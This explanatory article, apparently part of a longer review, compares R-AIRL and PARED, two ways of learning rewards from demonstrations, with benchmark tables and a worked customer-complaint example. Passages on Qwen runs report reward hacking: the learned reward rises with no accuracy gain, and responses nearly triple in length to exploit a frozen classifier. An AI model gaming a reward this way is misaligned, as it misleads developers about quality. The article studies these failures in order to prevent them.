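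In the main experiments, the classifier scored every token, every fifteenth token, or only the last one. The table compares accuracy after SFT with accuracy after training on the last-token reward. MMLU-Pro has difficult multiple-choice questions from many fields, and MedReason has questions from medical exams.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.1% → 85.8% | 66.6% → 80.6% | 76.6% → 90.4% |
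| MMLU-Pro | 48.1% → 48.5% | 47.2% → 43.3% | 53.9% → 55.6% |
| MedReason | 65.4% → 67.1% | 79.5% → 77.6% | 67.4% → 68.9% |

Fanconi and colleagues report that R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine settings. They count the best of the three scoring schemes in each setting, which could have inflated the total, but the last-token reward alone also beats SFT in seven. The three gains on GSM8K are large, but the other four are under two percentage points, within the margin of error.

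In some runs with Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, the learned reward rose during training without a lasting gain in accuracy. This was more common when the classifier scored more tokens, probably because each misjudged token added noise. Scoring every token also left Qwen2.5-7B with only 38.4% on GSM8K, far below SFT. The researchers chose which checkpoint to keep by validation accuracy. A developer with no correct answers to check against couldn't do that and would have been misled by the rising reward.

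In a larger version of the test with one wrong digit, they inserted a single error into correct solutions to GSM8K problems and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With every token scored, the drop was within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. That's a strong result, but the classifier had trained on errors of the same kinds, so it's less certain that it would detect a misread question or a missing step.

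Fanconi and colleagues say their method needs no external verifier, but on a maths problem, checking whether a solution matches the demonstrated answer is nearly the same as checking whether it is right. Training on actual correctness scored only one to three points higher on GSM8K. Much of R-AIRL's advantage over a plain classifier therefore comes from training it to treat the final answer as what matters. R-AIRL may also separate style from substance less well outside maths, because ChatGPT wrote the flawed solutions there and its style could be present in them.

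### A short list of features

Many tasks have no final answer to compare. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) instead limits the classifier's inputs. Its method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from Gemma 3 27B, the response's length, and the proportions of five topics that an algorithm finds in the vocabulary. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. Bold type or a stock phrase can affect the classifier's output only if it changes one of the eight numbers.

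GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The researchers used a separate classifier for each audience to choose among 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B. A judge preferred the chosen response to a random one 54% of the time for adults, which could be chance, and 63% of the time for children.

The classifiers were much better at their original task of telling demonstrations from model responses. A randomly chosen demonstration outscored a randomly chosen model response 87.5% of the time, while GPT-5.1 with the demonstrators' instructions outscored GPT-5.1 with neutral instructions 67.6% of the time. So even eight broad features carry considerable information about who wrote the text. Some of that may be intended, since GPT-5.1 is probably more helpful than the smaller model whatever its instructions.

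During training, Wiliński and colleagues refit the classifiers as the model changed. The table gives each trained model's win rate against its own starting model, excluding ties. "Scores only" means training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no classifier.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 51.7% |
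| Scores only, without SFT | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then scores only | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

PARED improved both models after SFT. For Qwen, it also beat maximising the two scores alone, so the demonstrations evidently supplied useful information about how to weigh the features. For Gemma, maximising the two scores alone did much better than PARED. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which strongly preferred Markdown in Soumik's tests, so some of these gains could reflect formatting. For both models, PARED training after SFT also moved the eight listed features further from the demonstrations' overall, so a closer match on those features doesn't explain the gains.

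When a classifier uses a short list of features, one kind of artifact is easy to find. With a classifier that was fitted once and then frozen, the Qwen model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, though the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier rewarded this growth: for adults, its terms for length and length squared add about 2.4 to the log-odds over that range, before interactions with other features. By the end, the model's responses nearly always outscored the demonstrations, but the win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting the classifier held the length to about 650 tokens. Removing length from the features also worked, and the win rate was 83.7% even with a frozen classifier, though this figure comes from a separate round of judging.

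PARED can't learn an intended property that nobody listed among its features. Suppose the demonstrators always ask about allergies before suggesting a medicine. Two replies with the same scores, topics and length get the same reward, even if only one asks about allergies. The model will learn or keep the habit only if the helpfulness score happens to reflect it, or if SFT taught it and the KL penalty preserves it. Training might remove the habit if replies without the question scored slightly higher on something else. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can't recover behaviour the features don't capture, but they didn't measure how much behaviour is lost this way.

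### Which differences count as intended

Each design makes a different assumption about which differences between good and bad examples the demonstrators meant.

| Design | Differences it treats as intended | A stock phrase that SFT copied | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT samples against original model | Whatever SFT taught | Fully rewarded | Anything SFT failed to teach |
| Joint learning | Every difference that remains | Rewarded until the model uses it as often as the demonstrators | Ways to improve on the demonstrators |
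| R-AIRL | Whatever goes with the demonstrated answer | Mostly cancels | Qualities that don't affect the answer |
| PARED | Differences in the listed features | Ignored unless a feature reflects it | Anything not on the list |

The company that trains a model to answer complaints wants courteous replies that offer the correct refund, and its staff happen to sign off with "Have a great day!" A classifier trained on samples from the SFT model would reward the courtesy, the correct refund and the sign-off. R-AIRL could treat the refund as the final answer, but it would then count a rude reply with the right refund as a good example. PARED would require the company to think of both a courtesy score and a refund check.

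The corrupted examples in R-AIRL suggest a way to handle this case. The company could have its staff rewrite some of their own replies to be rude, and others to offer the wrong refund, while keeping the sign-off. If the rewrites were the bad examples and the originals the good ones, the sign-off would appear equally often in both and would not affect the reward, while courtesy and the correct refund would raise it.
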